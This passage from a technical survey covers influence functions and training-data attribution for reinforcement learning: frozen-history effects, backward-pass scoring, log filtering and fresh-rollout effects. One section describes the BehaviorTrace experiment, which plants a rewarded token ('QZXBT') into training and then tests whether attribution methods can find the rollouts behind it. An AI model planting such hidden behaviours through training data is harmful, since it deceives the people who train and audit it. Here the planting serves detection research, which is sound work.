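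With three equal targets, skipping any one step gives 0.190. If the targets differ, the timing of the skipped step matters. With targets 1, 0 and 1, the run ends at 0.181. Skipping the first 1 lowers the result by 0.081 and skipping the last lowers it by 0.091, although the two items are identical and removing either changes the minimiser by −1/6.

### The step-specific effect as a product

Hara and colleagues derive a first-order formula for the step-specific effect for SGD in general by following the gap between the two runs. Let $L_t$ be the average loss on batch $t$ and $\eta_t$ the step size, so an ordinary step is $\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta_t \nabla L_t(\theta_t)$. Let $\theta'_t$ be the parameters of the run that leaves item $z$ out of step $k$, and $\delta_t = \theta'_t - \theta_t$ the gap.

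Up to step $k$ the gap is zero. At step $k$, the altered run misses the push that $z$ would have given it. If the batch has $b$ items and the divisor stays the same,

$$\delta_{k+1} = \frac{\eta_k}{b}\,\nabla \ell(z,\theta_k)$$

At every later step, both runs use the same batch, but they compute its gradient at different parameters. The gap changes by the difference between those gradients, and a first-order approximation replaces that difference with the batch's Hessian $H_t$ times the gap:

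$$\delta_{t+1} = \delta_t - \eta_t\big[\nabla L_t(\theta'_t) - \nabla L_t(\theta_t)\big] \approx (I - \eta_t H_t)\,\delta_t$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. Applying this rule from step $k+1$ to the last step $T$ gives

$$\delta_{T+1} \approx (I - \eta_T H_T)\cdots(I - \eta_{k+1}H_{k+1})\;\frac{\eta_k}{b}\,\nabla \ell(z,\theta_k)$$

The estimated change in the target function is $\nabla F(\theta_{T+1})^\top \delta_{T+1}$. If training uses the item in several passes, Hara and colleagues add up one such product for each use.

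In the example with three 1s, the loss is half the squared distance to the target. Its gradient at the start is −1 and its curvature is 1, so each later factor is 1 − 0.1 = 0.9. The formula gives −0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9 = −0.081, which is exact because a quadratic loss has the same curvature everywhere.

The factors describe how later training changes the gap. Each step shrinks the gap in directions where the loss on its batch has positive curvature, provided the step size isn't too large. It preserves the gap in flat directions and widens it where the curvature is negative. Wang and colleagues give the example of an early text about quantum computing, which matters less to the final model if many similar texts follow, because they would have taught it much the same thing anyway. If few follow, its influence lasts. In their estimates for a language model with 410 million parameters, influence was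 high for a very short period at the start of training, low for a long stretch, and gradually rose again towards the end.

The product also explains how the step-specific effect relates to the inverse-Hessian formula. Suppose training continues indefinitely near a minimum with a constant step size $\eta$ and Hessian $H$, using all the data at every step, and the item is missing from all of them. The gap is then a sum of contributions, one from each missing push, and the most recent have passed through the fewest factors. For a strictly convex loss and a small enough step, the factors add up to

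$$\eta\sum_{j=0}^{\infty}(I-\eta H)^j = H^{-1}$$

so the total gap is $\frac{1}{n}H^{-1}\nabla L(z,\hat\theta)$, as in Koh and Liang's formula. Comparing minimisers is thus a limiting case of comparing runs, in which the item would have returned for ever and the starting point no longer matters.

### Why an online log calls for the step-specific version

An online run is far from that limit. It trains on each episode for a few passes within one round and then discards it. The loss also changes from round to round, because the advantages and the policy in the denominator of the probability ratio change. The final policy therefore does not minimise any single loss over the whole log.

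Pooling all the episodes into one loss would not help, because that loss would usually have no minimum to compare with and without the episode. In the basic policy-gradient update, the loss for an action $a$ with advantage $\hat A$ is $-\hat A \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$. Some actions in the log did worse than average, so their advantage is negative and their loss falls without limit as their probability approaches zero. Clipping or a KL penalty can prevent this, but both are defined relative to a particular earlier policy, so the loss would again depend on the order of training.

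The recursion behind the frozen-history effect removes an episode from the round that used it and keeps the later updates in sequence, so it is a step-specific effect. Liu and colleagues confirm the match in their estimator for PPO. They track the gap using two matrices at each step, one for the changed parameters and one for the changed sampling. Setting the sampling matrix to zero leaves the product above, with the PPO loss in place of $\ell$. For other update rules, the derivative of the update map with respect to the learner's state replaces $I - \eta_t H_t$.

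Rege also classes the work of Hara and Wang as frozen-history. The learner in those papers doesn't affect its data, so the later batches would have been the same if earlier data had been removed.

Reinforcement learning does make one difference to the factors. Consider a policy with two actions that stores a single number $u$ and chooses the first action with probability $\pi = 1/(1+e^{-u})$. When both runs train on a logged choice of the first action with advantage $\hat A$, the gap in $u$ is multiplied by approximately

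$$1 - \alpha \hat A\, \pi(1-\pi)$$

where $\alpha$ is the step size. A positive advantage shrinks the gap, but a negative one enlarges it. If $\alpha$ is 0.5, $\pi$ is 0.5 and $\hat A$ is −1, the gap grows by 12.5 per cent in that step. So even this tiny model, with no neural network involved, lacks the convexity that the classical formula assumes.

### When influence functions fail on fixed data

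Influence functions often fail to predict the result of retraining even on fixed data, so they may seem an odd comparison for the frozen-history effect. In Koh and Liang's own tests, the predictions closely matched retraining for a logistic regression that recognised handwritten digits, and the correlation between predicted and actual changes was 0.86 for a small convolutional network that hadn't converged. They retrained the network from its already trained parameters, which is closer to what the formula describes than retraining from scratch. Later researchers found much poorer agreement in neural networks.

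*If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (Bae, Ng and colleagues, 2022) splits the mismatch into five parts and measures each on tasks ranging from regression to language modelling. Three parts arise because retraining and the formula answer different questions, and the other two are calculation errors. The table shows these alongside the product formula for a frozen-history rerun.

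| Source of mismatch | Inverse-Hessian formula against retraining from scratch | Product formula against a frozen-history rerun |
|---|---|---|
| Warm start | The formula starts from the trained model, while retraining may reach a different minimum | Absent, because both runs are identical up to the removal |
| Proximity | A damping term, which makes the Hessian invertible, also holds the parameters near their old values | Absent, because the formula inverts nothing |
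| Non-convergence | Some of the measured change comes from further training, not from the removal | Absent, because both runs take the same steps |
| Linearisation | A straight-line estimate replaces the true response | Present at every later step |
| Solver | Software only approximates the inverse | Present if software approximates the Hessians |

Bae and colleagues found that the first three parts accounted for most of the mismatch. In most of their networks, the last two were at least ten times smaller. They concluded that practical influence functions are fairly accurate estimates of something other than the leave-one-out effect, which they call the proximal Bregman response function. For removing $z$ from a model with trained parameters $\theta_0$, it is the solution of

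$$\min_\theta\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} D_i\big(h_\theta(x_i), h_{\theta_0}(x_i)\big) - \frac{1}{n}L(z,\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta-\theta_0\rVert^2$$

Here $h_\theta(x_i)$ is the model's output for input $x_i$. The Bregman divergence $D_i$ measures how far that output has moved. It equals the item's loss at the new output minus a linear approximation of that loss made at the old output. The solution raises the loss on $z$ while keeping the other outputs and the parameters close to those of the trained model.

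*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) adopted this reinterpretation for language models, and *Groups Don't Move as One* (2026) still judges estimates against the proximal response rather than the response to the reweighted training objective. According to *Steering by Influence* (2026), the damped formula is the exact influence function for the proximal response and looks like an approximation only when one compares it with retraining.

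The reinterpretation doesn't transfer directly to a reinforcement learning log. According to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), it assumes, among other things, that the loss is convex in the model's outputs. The usual classification loss is convex, but the policy-gradient loss for an action with a negative advantage is concave. Applying the damped formula to a final policy and its logged episodes would therefore not estimate the frozen-history effect, and without further work it would not estimate a well-defined proximal response either.

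The product formula avoids the first three problems, but linearisation may be a much larger problem for it than it was for Bae and colleagues. They measured the linearisation error close to a trained model, while the product has to approximate the gap through every remaining step of a run. *Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do* (Schioppa, Filippova and colleagues, 2023) studies this situation, and first shows that the lack of convexity is less damaging than it seems. If the Hessian is invertible, a minimum of the original loss has a minimum of the slightly altered loss nearby, and the inverse-Hessian formula locates it to first order. But retraining is not guaranteed to reach that minimum.

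They also examined TracIn, a popular method that adds up products of gradients at saved checkpoints. TracIn leaves out how each step affects the next, which is equivalent to setting all the later factors to 1. In the example with three 1s, it would estimate the effect of removing the first step as −0.1 instead of −0.081. Schioppa and colleagues restored the missing term and obtained a recursion equivalent to Hara's.

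Restoring it exposed a more serious problem, which is that the derivative can grow as training continues, until the gap between the runs is too large for a straight-line estimate. With a step size of 0.1, the gap along a direction with a constant curvature of −1 would grow by a factor of 1.1 per step, or about 117 over fifty steps. In experiments with the language model BERT and the image classifier ResNet, the predictions became less accurate as training continued, even when the altered run used the same batches in the same order. Schioppa and colleagues concluded that influence functions can predict the result of a limited number of further training steps, but not of retraining in general.

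Those experiments held the later data fixed, as a frozen-history rerun does, so their result applies directly. The mathematical guarantees are mixed as well. For non-convex losses, Hara and colleagues' bound on the error grows exponentially with the square root of the number of steps. Wang and colleagues prove a bound that doesn't grow with the length of training, but only for suitably small step sizes and under assumptions that simplify real training.

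The two questions still match, because the frozen-history effect and the step-specific effect on a fixed dataset both compare a run with the same run minus one contribution. Both effects have an exact value even when every formula for estimating it is poor. But a formula that was accurate for a logistic regression, or over a few steps of fine-tuning, may be inaccurate over hundreds of PPO updates. Anyone who can repeat the updates from the log can check the formula's estimate against an actual rerun.

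## Computing the frozen-history effect, and how accurate the estimates are

The most direct way to compute a frozen-history effect is to load the last checkpoint before the episode's first update and repeat every later update from the log, leaving the episode out. This requires no new episodes. It is often practical for one suspicious episode, but scoring every episode in a run requires a method that uses less compute.

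### The cost of literal reruns

Liu and colleagues report that in Ant, the four-legged robot, a round took 1.5 seconds of data collection and 17.7 seconds of training, so reusing the logged rollouts saves less than a tenth of the time. Their full run had 500 rounds of 4,096 records each, or about two million records. Rerunning training separately for each record would take about 290 years at that speed, since each rerun would cover half the run on average. One rerun per episode would still take about a year if episodes lasted 300 steps.

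The compute needed to measure every episode's effect grows with the square of the run's length, because a longer run has both more episodes to remove and more updates to repeat. Hiraoka, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Which Experiences Are Influential for RL Agents?*, faced the same problem in a branch of reinforcement learning where training reuses experiences stored in a buffer many times. They define an experience's influence by retraining on the buffer without it. For Humanoid, a simulated walking robot, they estimated that doing this for every experience would take more than 460 days.

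Their alternative, PIToD, took about a day. It trains only a random half of the network's parameters on each experience, and later uses the other half as a stand-in for a model that was never trained on it. In their test, the half trained on an experience fitted it better than the other half did for over 90 per cent of experiences in the critic and over 70 per cent in the policy. Predicting how retraining would change the agent's behaviour is a much harder test. PIToD also has to be part of training from the start, so it can't score an existing log.

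### Effects smaller than the noise

A single rerun may not reveal an episode's effect, even when rerunning is feasible. Liu and colleagues describe the signal from one record as extremely weak compared with the random variation between retraining runs that generate new episodes. Freezing the log removes the variation from the environment and from sampling. If the rerun also keeps the logged minibatches, the remaining noise comes from the hardware, for example when processors add numbers in a varying order and round them differently.

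Deng and colleagues found that this noise was small compared with the errors of the usual estimates, but one episode's effect can be small too. A simple check is to rerun the log twice with nothing removed. If the two final models differ by as much as the measured effect, a single comparison can't show that the episode was responsible. The target function also affects how small a change can be measured. A success rate on twenty prompts moves in steps of five percentage points, whereas the log-probability of an answer can show much smaller changes.

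Rerunning training in the logged minibatch order gives a definite answer for that order, but another shuffle of the same episodes could give a different one. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025) treats the result of training as a distribution over possible runs, and attribution as measuring how that distribution depends on the data. On a frozen log, this would mean rerunning training on many shuffles, with and without the episode, and comparing the averages.

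Estimating an episode's average effect over shuffled orders can take many runs. Suppose that removing the episode changes the target function by 0.001 on average, while shuffling changes it with a standard deviation of 0.01. Reducing the standard error of the comparison to half the effect would take about 800 runs with the episode and 800 without it. Using the same shuffles with and without the episode reduces this number if the paired runs stay close together. The average shows what such an episode tends to do under a given training recipe, but the logged order is the relevant one for explaining a particular model.

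Live training varies far more. Nautiyal trained three models that differed only in random seed, and they gave the planted answer on 100, 40 and 70 per cent of the test prompts. These differences are at least as large as the effect of removing all the boosted rollouts in the earlier experiment.

### Scoring the whole log in one backward pass

The product formula from the previous section estimates the effect of a removal without a rerun. Computing it forwards requires tracking a separate gap between the two runs for every record. But all the gaps pass through the same later updates and are multiplied by the same target gradient at the end. Liu and colleagues therefore work backwards from that gradient, which handles every record in one sweep.

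Leaving out their sampling term, the procedure is:

1. Compute the gradient of the target function at the final parameters, and call this vector $u$.
2. Go to the last update. Score each record $z$ in its minibatch by comparing $u$ with the record's own gradient:

$$\text{score}(z) = \frac{\eta_t}{b}\; u^\top \nabla \ell(z, \theta_t)$$

3. Carry $u$ back through that update:

$$u \leftarrow u - \eta_t H_t u$$

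4. Go to the previous update and repeat steps 2 and 3, until the start of the log.

At each point, $u$ measures how much a small change in the parameters at that point would affect the final result. The score is the predicted change in the target function if the record had been left out of that update.

Step 3 needs only the product $H_t u$. Computing the full Hessian $H_t$ would be impossible for a network with a million parameters, because the matrix would have a trillion entries. Software can compute the product directly by differentiating the single number $u^\top \nabla L_t(\theta_t)$ while treating $u$ as constant. This takes about as much computation as a few ordinary gradients.

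For example, in the one-number model from the previous section, $x$ starts at 0, moves a tenth of the way towards the targets 1, 0 and 1 in turn, and ends at 0.181. The target function is the final value of $x$, so in the sweep $u$ starts at 1 and shrinks by a tenth with each step back.

| Update | $x$ before | Target | $u$ | Backward-pass score | Score with $u$ kept at 1 | True effect of skipping |
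|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.090 | 1 | 1 | −0.091 | −0.091 | −0.091 |
| 2 | 0.100 | 0 | 0.9 | +0.009 | +0.010 | +0.009 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.81 | −0.081 | −0.100 | −0.081 |

The sixth column shows what TracIn would compute, because TracIn skips step 3. In this example, it wrongly ranks the first update as more influential than the last. In general, TracIn also uses the target gradient at each update instead of the final one. It is popular largely because it needs only gradients.

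An episode's score is the sum of the scores of all its records in all passes. This sum is exact for the derivative, but the effect of actually removing several records together isn't always the sum of their separate effects. In Liu and colleagues' six control environments, the sweep took between 54 and 96 per cent as long as the training it analysed. It needs the parameters from just before every update, so one has to save them or recompute them from checkpoints.

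### What the pass takes as given

Step 1 needs a target function with a gradient, and expected reward is awkward because it depends on what the policy samples. Hu and colleagues designed a substitute:

$$F(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[\hat A_{\text{ref}}(s,a)\,\log \pi_\theta(a\mid s)\big]$$

$F$ is computed from situations, actions and advantages supplied by a fixed reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and it rises when the trained policy makes the better actions more likely. Liu and colleagues use the final policy as the reference and collect a new batch of episodes from it. They use these episodes only to measure $F$, so the training history stays frozen. With exact advantages, the gradient of $F$ at the final policy matches that of expected reward up to a constant factor. A small predicted change in $F$ therefore indicates a change in expected reward, but a large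 one may not.

A literal rerun could either recompute the advantages, the policy in the denominator of the probability ratio, and the reference for the KL penalty, or keep them as logged. The pass estimates a rerun that keeps all three as logged, because its formula has no term for changes in them. A rerun that recomputes them has a different true effect, so any disagreement with the pass would not be purely approximation error. Liu and colleagues apply the pass to the KL version of PPO because clipping makes the gradient jump at the clipping limits, where a derivative predicts poorly.

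For a language model with 2.7 billion parameters, of which they trained only a small set of added weights, they replaced the Hessian with a cheaper approximation. A training step with filtering then took about 1.5 times as long as a normal one. In the form that Deng and colleagues give, this approximation averages the products of each record's gradient with itself:

$$H_t \approx \frac{1}{b}\sum_{z} \nabla\ell(z,\theta_t)\,\nabla\ell(z,\theta_t)^\top$$

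Such a matrix never has negative curvature, so with small steps it can only shrink the gap between the two runs and cannot represent the growth that negative advantages can cause.

### Tests against retraining on the same rollouts

Liu and colleagues compared both methods with actual retraining on fixed rollouts, over horizons of one to five rounds. The backward pass estimates correlated highly with the retraining results, and the correlation fell slowly as the horizon grew. TracIn also correlated highly over one round but failed to capture effects over longer horizons, as expected, because it ignores later updates and a one-round horizon has few of them. Their text does not give correlation coefficients for this comparison or name the environment. The coefficients they report come from tests that generated new rollouts after the removal.

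The earlier workshop paper *Non-Local Data Attribution for On-policy Reinforcement Learning*, which introduced the name replay-LOO, also reports that its estimates correlate strongly with the results of leave-one-out retraining on fixed buffers. Its target functions use later rollouts from a better-performing policy.

These results are encouraging for windows of a few rounds, but the control runs in Liu and colleagues' main experiments lasted 50 to 500 rounds. A high correlation also doesn't show that the estimated effects are the right size. An estimate that was always half the true effect would correlate perfectly with it. That estimate would still pick out the worst records, but it would understate how much any one episode had contributed.

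### Where the errors come from

Deng and colleagues divide the errors in such estimates into those that arise because the formula describes a different training procedure from the one that ran, those that arise because it is a linear approximation, and a small remainder from hardware and rounding. They found that the most important mismatch in the procedure was the optimiser, because the usual formula assumes plain SGD even for models trained with AdamW.

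The table compares that formula with the AdamW version by the rank correlation between each one's scores and the effects of actual removal on fixed datasets. A correlation of 1 means the same order, and 0 means no relation.

| Model trained with AdamW | Learning rate | SGD formula | AdamW formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small network, handwritten digits | 0.001 | 0.075 | 0.205 |
| Small network, handwritten digits | 0.00001 | 0.715 | 0.786 |
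| GPT-2, Wikipedia text | 0.0001 | 0.372 | 0.734 |
| GPT-2, Wikipedia text | 0.00001 | 0.480 | 0.842 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, instructions | 0.000006 | 0.156 | 0.276 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, instructions | 0.0000005 | 0.330 | 0.665 |

The correction helped in every case, but the learning rate affected accuracy about as much. Larger steps move the parameters further from the point where the linear approximation is accurate, and the errors accumulate over the remaining updates. Within a single training step, when only a few updates remained, the corrected scores ranked examples almost perfectly at every learning rate tested.

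Deng and colleagues also derive a formula that predicts which scores will be inaccurate. It needs one extra Hessian-vector product per update and no retraining. In small image models, its rank correlation with the actual error in the predicted parameter change was between 0.83 and 0.89. Someone scoring a log could use it to decide which episodes to check by actually rerunning training without them.

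All of these experiments used supervised learning, and Deng and colleagues leave reinforcement learning to future work. The same problems might occur there, because Liu and colleagues' backward pass assumes SGD, but they trained Ant, two other robots and the language model with Adam. They acknowledge the mismatch and note that the method still worked in practice.

They also prove that the straight-line error is small if the product of the learning rate, the largest curvature, the number of updates per round and the number of remaining rounds is at most 1. In Ant, they measured a curvature of about 2,400 and used a learning rate of 0.0001. They made twenty passes over the data, which means at least twenty updates per round, so the product is at least 4.8 even with one round remaining. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee accurate estimates in Ant, though they may still be good.

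### Filtering a log and training on it again

Researchers have mostly used these scores to remove harmful data. In single-round tests, Hu and colleagues removed every record with a negative TracIn score and retrained from the start of the round on the rest, which consistently improved the policy's reward. Their full algorithm, iterative influence-based filtering (IIF), does this in every round. To save time, it computes all the scores from the gradients at the start of the round and uses the same buffer to define the target function. IIF matched standard PPO's performance in 20 to 67 per cent fewer rounds, while filtering at random did worse than no filtering. When they trained a language model to produce less toxic text, IIF cut total running time to about a quarter.

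RINSE, Liu and colleagues' filter, extends this to several rounds and reruns the training. It first trains normally for a window of up to five rounds, stopping early if the average reward falls, and scores every record with the backward pass. It then discards a share of the records with negative influence, usually 10 per cent, returns to the policy from the start of the window, and trains again on the remaining log. The retrained policy collects the data for the next window.

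By the second round of the rerun, the logged records are off-policy. RINSE keeps the policy that collected the data in the denominator of the probability ratio, but takes the KL penalty's reference from the retraining run. This correction works only while the retrained policy remains similar to the one that collected the data. In tests with windows of up to ten rounds, the benefit levelled off at about five rounds, and the longest windows sometimes did slightly worse.

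Liu and colleagues report that RINSE needed an average of 42.8 per cent fewer rollouts than standard PPO to reach the same performance. Their figures for the separate environments average slightly more, at 44.2 per cent, and range from 25 per cent in Ant to 55 per cent in HalfCheetah, another simulated robot. RINSE saved time less consistently, because scoring and retraining made each round take 62 to 128 per cent longer. It took about two-thirds of PPO's time in BipedalWalker, where a two-legged robot learns to walk, but took 16 per cent longer than PPO in FrozenLake.

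These gains show that the filter is useful, but not that its scores accurately estimate the frozen-history effect. In the same six environments, IIF also reduced the rollouts needed by about 32 per cent on average, even though it used the TracIn scores that fail over longer horizons. Hu and colleagues say that their scores lack a clear counterfactual interpretation. A filter only has to rank enough bad records near the bottom. Many bad records have advantages with the wrong sign, so a score that detects them can help even if it is a poor estimate of their effect on the finished model.

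Filtering also removes many records together, and their joint effect can differ from the sum of their separate effects. If the scores were exact and additive, discarding every record with a negative score should work best. Hu and colleagues found that this was often worse than discarding only some of them, and in HalfCheetah, Liu and colleagues got lower final rewards with filtering than without it. Zhang, Xiong and Zhang (2026), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning Using Routed Ensembles and Trajectory Attribution*, found strong interactions when they attributed performance to whole training tasks. In a synthetic environment built around synergy between tasks, TracIn's predictions had a rank correlation of only 0.16 with the true gains, compared with 0.91 for a model that could represent interactions.

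Other parts of the algorithm also contribute to the result. When Liu and colleagues replaced RINSE's adjustable window with a fixed one, progress in Ant and BipedalWalker became slow and erratic, even though they still scored episodes with the backward pass. Each new window also starts with episodes from the filtered policy, so the final reward reflects a live run with changed data. Validating the scores requires removing individual episodes, or small groups, and comparing the predictions with reruns on the frozen log.

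### Finding the episodes behind a behaviour

Nautiyal's BehaviorTrace tests whether gradient scores can find the rollouts that taught a model something specific. It uses the planted answer "QZXBT" described earlier, but gives the bonus only in the first 200 of 1,000 training steps. In those steps, a random half of the rollouts received the bonus if they contained the word. The boosted rollouts made up about 9 per cent of the total.

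Each method ranked all the rollouts by comparing each one's gradient with the gradient for producing the planted word. If k rollouts were boosted, a method's precision was the share of its top k that were boosted. As a control, Nautiyal ranked the rollouts by gradient size alone, which ignores the behaviour.

| Precision | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient direction, all steps | 0.404 | 0.383 | 0.421 |
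| TracIn, all steps | 0.402 | 0.392 | 0.413 |
| Gradient size only, all steps | 0.422 | 0.396 | 0.385 |
| Chance, all steps | 0.094 | 0.094 | 0.086 |
| Gradient direction, early steps with an update | 0.473 | 0.451 | 0.460 |
| Chance, early steps with an update | 0.472 | 0.468 | 0.432 |

The scores did four times better than chance, but gradient size did equally well. The bonuses created the differences in reward that GRPO needs, so the steps with large gradients tended to be those with boosted rollouts. Among the early steps that produced an update, every method performed at roughly chance level. The scores identified which steps trained the model, but not which rollouts contained the behaviour. They could hardly have done better, because this part of the experiment recorded one gradient per step and gave all the rollouts in a step the same score.

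Nautiyal then generated new answers from a checkpoint and computed a separate gradient for each one. The task was to rank answers with the planted word above other answers to the same question. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. By this point, 82 to 93 per cent of the answers contained the word, so answers without it were improbable for the model. In the third run, ranking answers by their average token log-probability scored 0.724, compared with 0.669 for gradient direction.

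After Nautiyal adjusted for this, gradient direction scored 0.486, 0.624 and 0.629 in the three runs, and gradient size scored 0.726, 0.524 and 0.737. Neither was reliably better than chance. With a fresh set of answers from the second run's checkpoint, the score for direction fell from 0.624 to 0.526, which is hard to distinguish from chance. Someone who tested only one run with one set of answers could have concluded that direction or size was reliably better than chance.

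The gradients of the planted word's own tokens gave a clearer signal. In all three runs, their cosine similarity to a target gradient taken from real answers containing the word was between 0.11 and 0.30. When Nautiyal instead built the target by putting the word at the start of a reply, the similarity was close to zero or negative, so a poor choice of target function can hide a connection that is present in the data. The planted word is also an unusually easy case, because a habit such as flattery is spread over a whole answer and may not leave such a concentrated trace.

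BehaviorTrace compares scores with a list of rollouts that received a bonus, not with a frozen-history rerun for each rollout. A rollout that received its bonus after the model had already learned the answer may have had almost no effect, so even perfect frozen-history scores might not reproduce the list. None of the tested methods carried effects through later updates, so the backward pass remains untested on this problem. It should at least beat gradient size and answer probability over several runs. Until a method does that, retraining once without a whole suspected group and once without a random group of the same size gives stronger evidence about a behaviour's origin than any ranking of single rollouts.

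## What the definition leaves out: the episode's effect on later rollouts

By design, the frozen-history effect excludes an episode's effect on the rollouts the learner generates later. Rege derives an exact expression for the omitted part and gives a two-round bandit example in which it is large enough to reverse the sign of an episode's influence.

### The fresh-rollout effect

Removing an episode cannot change the episodes before it, or the episode itself, because the learner updates only after seeing it. Rege therefore fixes the log up to and including episode $k$ and lets everything afterwards vary. Call any possible remainder of the log a continuation, $c$. Two quantities depend on the weight $w$ that episode $k$ has in training. One is the probability $Q_w(c)$ that the learner generates the continuation, and the other is the value $G_w(c)$ of the target function after training on it.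 The expected outcome is

$$\Psi(w) = \sum_c Q_w(c)\, G_w(c)$$

and the fresh-rollout effect of removing the episode is $\Psi(0) - \Psi(1)$. The frozen-history effect is $G_0(c) - G_1(c)$ for the single continuation in the log, so the probabilities play no part in it.

When training collects a whole buffer before each update, removing an episode doesn't change the other episodes in its buffer, as Liu and colleagues point out. Its removal affects sampling only from the next buffer onward.

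A small bandit has few enough continuations to compute $\Psi$ exactly. In larger environments, researchers have to estimate it by repeating live training many times. Liu and colleagues tested their scores on two simulated robots over just two rounds. They removed 100 different subsets of 4,096 records and retrained 32 times without each subset, for a total of 3,200 retraining runs per robot for each of three random seeds.

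### What the product rule gives

To find the effect of a small change in the episode's weight, Rege differentiates $\Psi$ at $w=1$. Each term of the sum is a product of two functions of $w$, so the product rule gives

$$\Psi'(1) = \sum_c Q_1(c)\, G_1'(c) \;+\; \sum_c Q_1'(c)\, G_1(c)$$

In the first sum, $G_1'(c)$ is the frozen-history derivative $I_k$ for a log that continues with $c$. The sum weights it by the probability that the original learner generates $c$, so the total is the expected frozen-history derivative. This is Rege's Theorem 1:

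$$I_k^{\text{fresh}} \;=\; \mathbb{E}\big[\,I_k \,\big|\, z_1,\dots,z_k\,\big] \;+\; \underbrace{\sum_c Q_1'(c)\, G_1(c)}_{\text{sampling term}}$$

The sampling term multiplies the change in each continuation's probability by that continuation's outcome. The theorem requires only that the number of possible continuations is finite and that their probabilities and outcomes change smoothly with the weight. If the learner does not affect its later data, every $Q_1'(c)$ is zero and the theorem reduces to Proposition 1.

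A similar identity holds for outright removal. Adding and subtracting $\sum_c Q_1(c)\,G_0(c)$ gives

$$\Psi(0)-\Psi(1) = \sum_c Q_1(c)\big[G_0(c)-G_1(c)\big] + \sum_c \big[Q_0(c)-Q_1(c)\big]\,G_0(c)$$

The first sum averages the frozen-history effect over the logs that the original learner might have produced. One could instead average over the logs that the altered learner might produce, and adjust the second sum to match. The two splits agree for a tiny change in the episode's weight, but they can differ noticeably when the episode is removed entirely.

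The same two-part derivative also occurs outside data attribution. *Gradient Estimation Using Stochastic Computation Graphs* (Schulman, Heess and colleagues, 2015) gives the general rule that when a parameter affects both a random draw and what is done with the result, the derivative of the average has one term for each effect. *Optimal Classification under Performative Distribution Shift* (2024) splits a gradient this way for classifiers whose deployment changes the population they classify.

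Researchers in meta-reinforcement learning had unintentionally left out the sampling term. They train a starting policy to perform well on a new task after a little practice. The starting policy affects the final reward through both the practice episodes it generates and the update on them, but the gradient used by MAML, a popular method, treated the practice episodes as fixed. In *Some Considerations on Learning to Explore via Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, Stadie, Yang and colleagues (2018) applied the product rule and obtained MAML's gradient plus a term that credits practice episodes with the reward earned after the update. Including this term sped up learning in Krazy World, a grid game whose rules change from task to task, although MAML eventually reached a comparable score.

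Liu and colleagues include the sampling term in their estimator by adding a correction to the product formula. Let $\delta$ be the gap between the altered and original parameters, and $\delta_{\text{start}}$ the gap at the start of the current round, when the policy generates its episodes. Each update in a later round then changes the gap according to

$$\delta \;\leftarrow\; (I-\eta_t H_t)\,\delta \;-\; \frac{\eta_t}{b}\sum_{x}\nabla\ell(x,\theta_t)\,\big[\nabla\log\pi_{\text{start}}(a_x\mid s_x)^\top \delta_{\text{start}}\big]$$

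The bracket is a single number for each record $x$ that estimates how much more often, proportionally, the altered policy would have taken the logged action. If the altered policy would have taken it 2 per cent more often, the record's gradient gets 2 per cent more weight. The correction is approximate because it accounts for changes in which action the policy chooses in each situation, but not for changes in how likely the policy is to reach that situation.

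### The sampling term as a covariance

The probabilities of all continuations add up to 1, so their changes add up to zero. Subtracting the same constant $b$ from every outcome therefore doesn't change the sampling term. Rege subtracts the value of the target function immediately after episode $k$'s own update. The sampling term then measures how much the later rounds change this value, and whether the episode makes increases or decreases more likely.

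Let $S(c) = Q_1'(c)/Q_1(c)$ be the proportional rate at which a continuation becomes more likely as the episode's weight increases. The sampling term can then be written as an average over the continuations that the original learner generates:

$$\sum_c Q_1'(c)\,G_1(c) \;=\; \mathbb{E}\big[(G_1-b)\,S\big] \;=\; \operatorname{Cov}(G_1,\,S)$$

The last step follows because $S$ averages to zero. The covariance is positive if the episode makes continuations with high outcomes more likely. It is zero if the episode doesn't affect what the learner does next, if every continuation leads to the same outcome, or if the changes in probability are unrelated to the outcomes.

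This expression has the same form as the policy gradient, but the rest of the training run replaces the episode, and the target's final value replaces the episode's reward. The constant $b$ corresponds to the average reward that algorithms subtract to obtain advantages. Schulman and colleagues note that subtracting such a baseline leaves the expected gradient unchanged but usually makes sampled estimates much less noisy.

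Rege also divides the sampling term among the later rounds. Let $V_t$ be the expected final value of the target just before item $t$ arrives, and $V_{t+1}(z)$ the expected value once the item has turned out to be $z$. Let $\dot K_t(z)$ be the rate at which the probability of $z$ changes with the weight of episode $k$, for a given log up to that point. Then

$$\text{sampling term} \;=\; \sum_{t=k+1}^{T} \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_z \dot K_t(z)\,\big(V_{t+1}(z)-V_t\big)\Big]$$

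The difference in the inner bracket works like an advantage, since it measures how much better the run's expected final outcome is after this item than before it. An early episode in a run of 500 rounds has hundreds of such contributions, which may partly cancel.

An episode in the last round has no later rollouts to affect, so its frozen-history and fresh-rollout effects are equal. This requires the target function to depend only on the final parameters. Expected reward in a given environment meets this condition, even though it is an average over actions sampled from the final policy. The condition fails if someone measures success on a batch of test answers generated by the final policy and keeps that batch fixed when rerunning training without the episode. Generating those answers is another round of sampling, and keeping them fixed would hide the last episode's effect on them.

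### A two-round bandit in which the sign reverses

Rege's Theorem 4 states that the expected frozen-history derivative can be negative when the fresh-rollout derivative is positive. The proof returns to the two-lever bandit with the update rule given earlier, but uses a different starting point and larger steps. One set of values that meets its conditions is as follows:

- The left lever always pays, and the right lever pays 95 per cent of the time.
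- The learner starts with a probability of 1/4 of pulling left.
- In the first episode it pulls left and wins.
- The step size is $(\ln 3)/4$, or about 0.275, in the first round and 1.5 in the second.
- The target function is the final probability of pulling left.

The rule divides the step size by the probability of the pull, so the first update adds $\frac{(\ln 3)/4}{1/4} = \ln 3$ to the log-odds of pulling left. This raises the log-odds from $-\ln 3$ to 0, so the learner pulls left with probability 1/2 in round two. Without the first update, that probability would still be 1/4.

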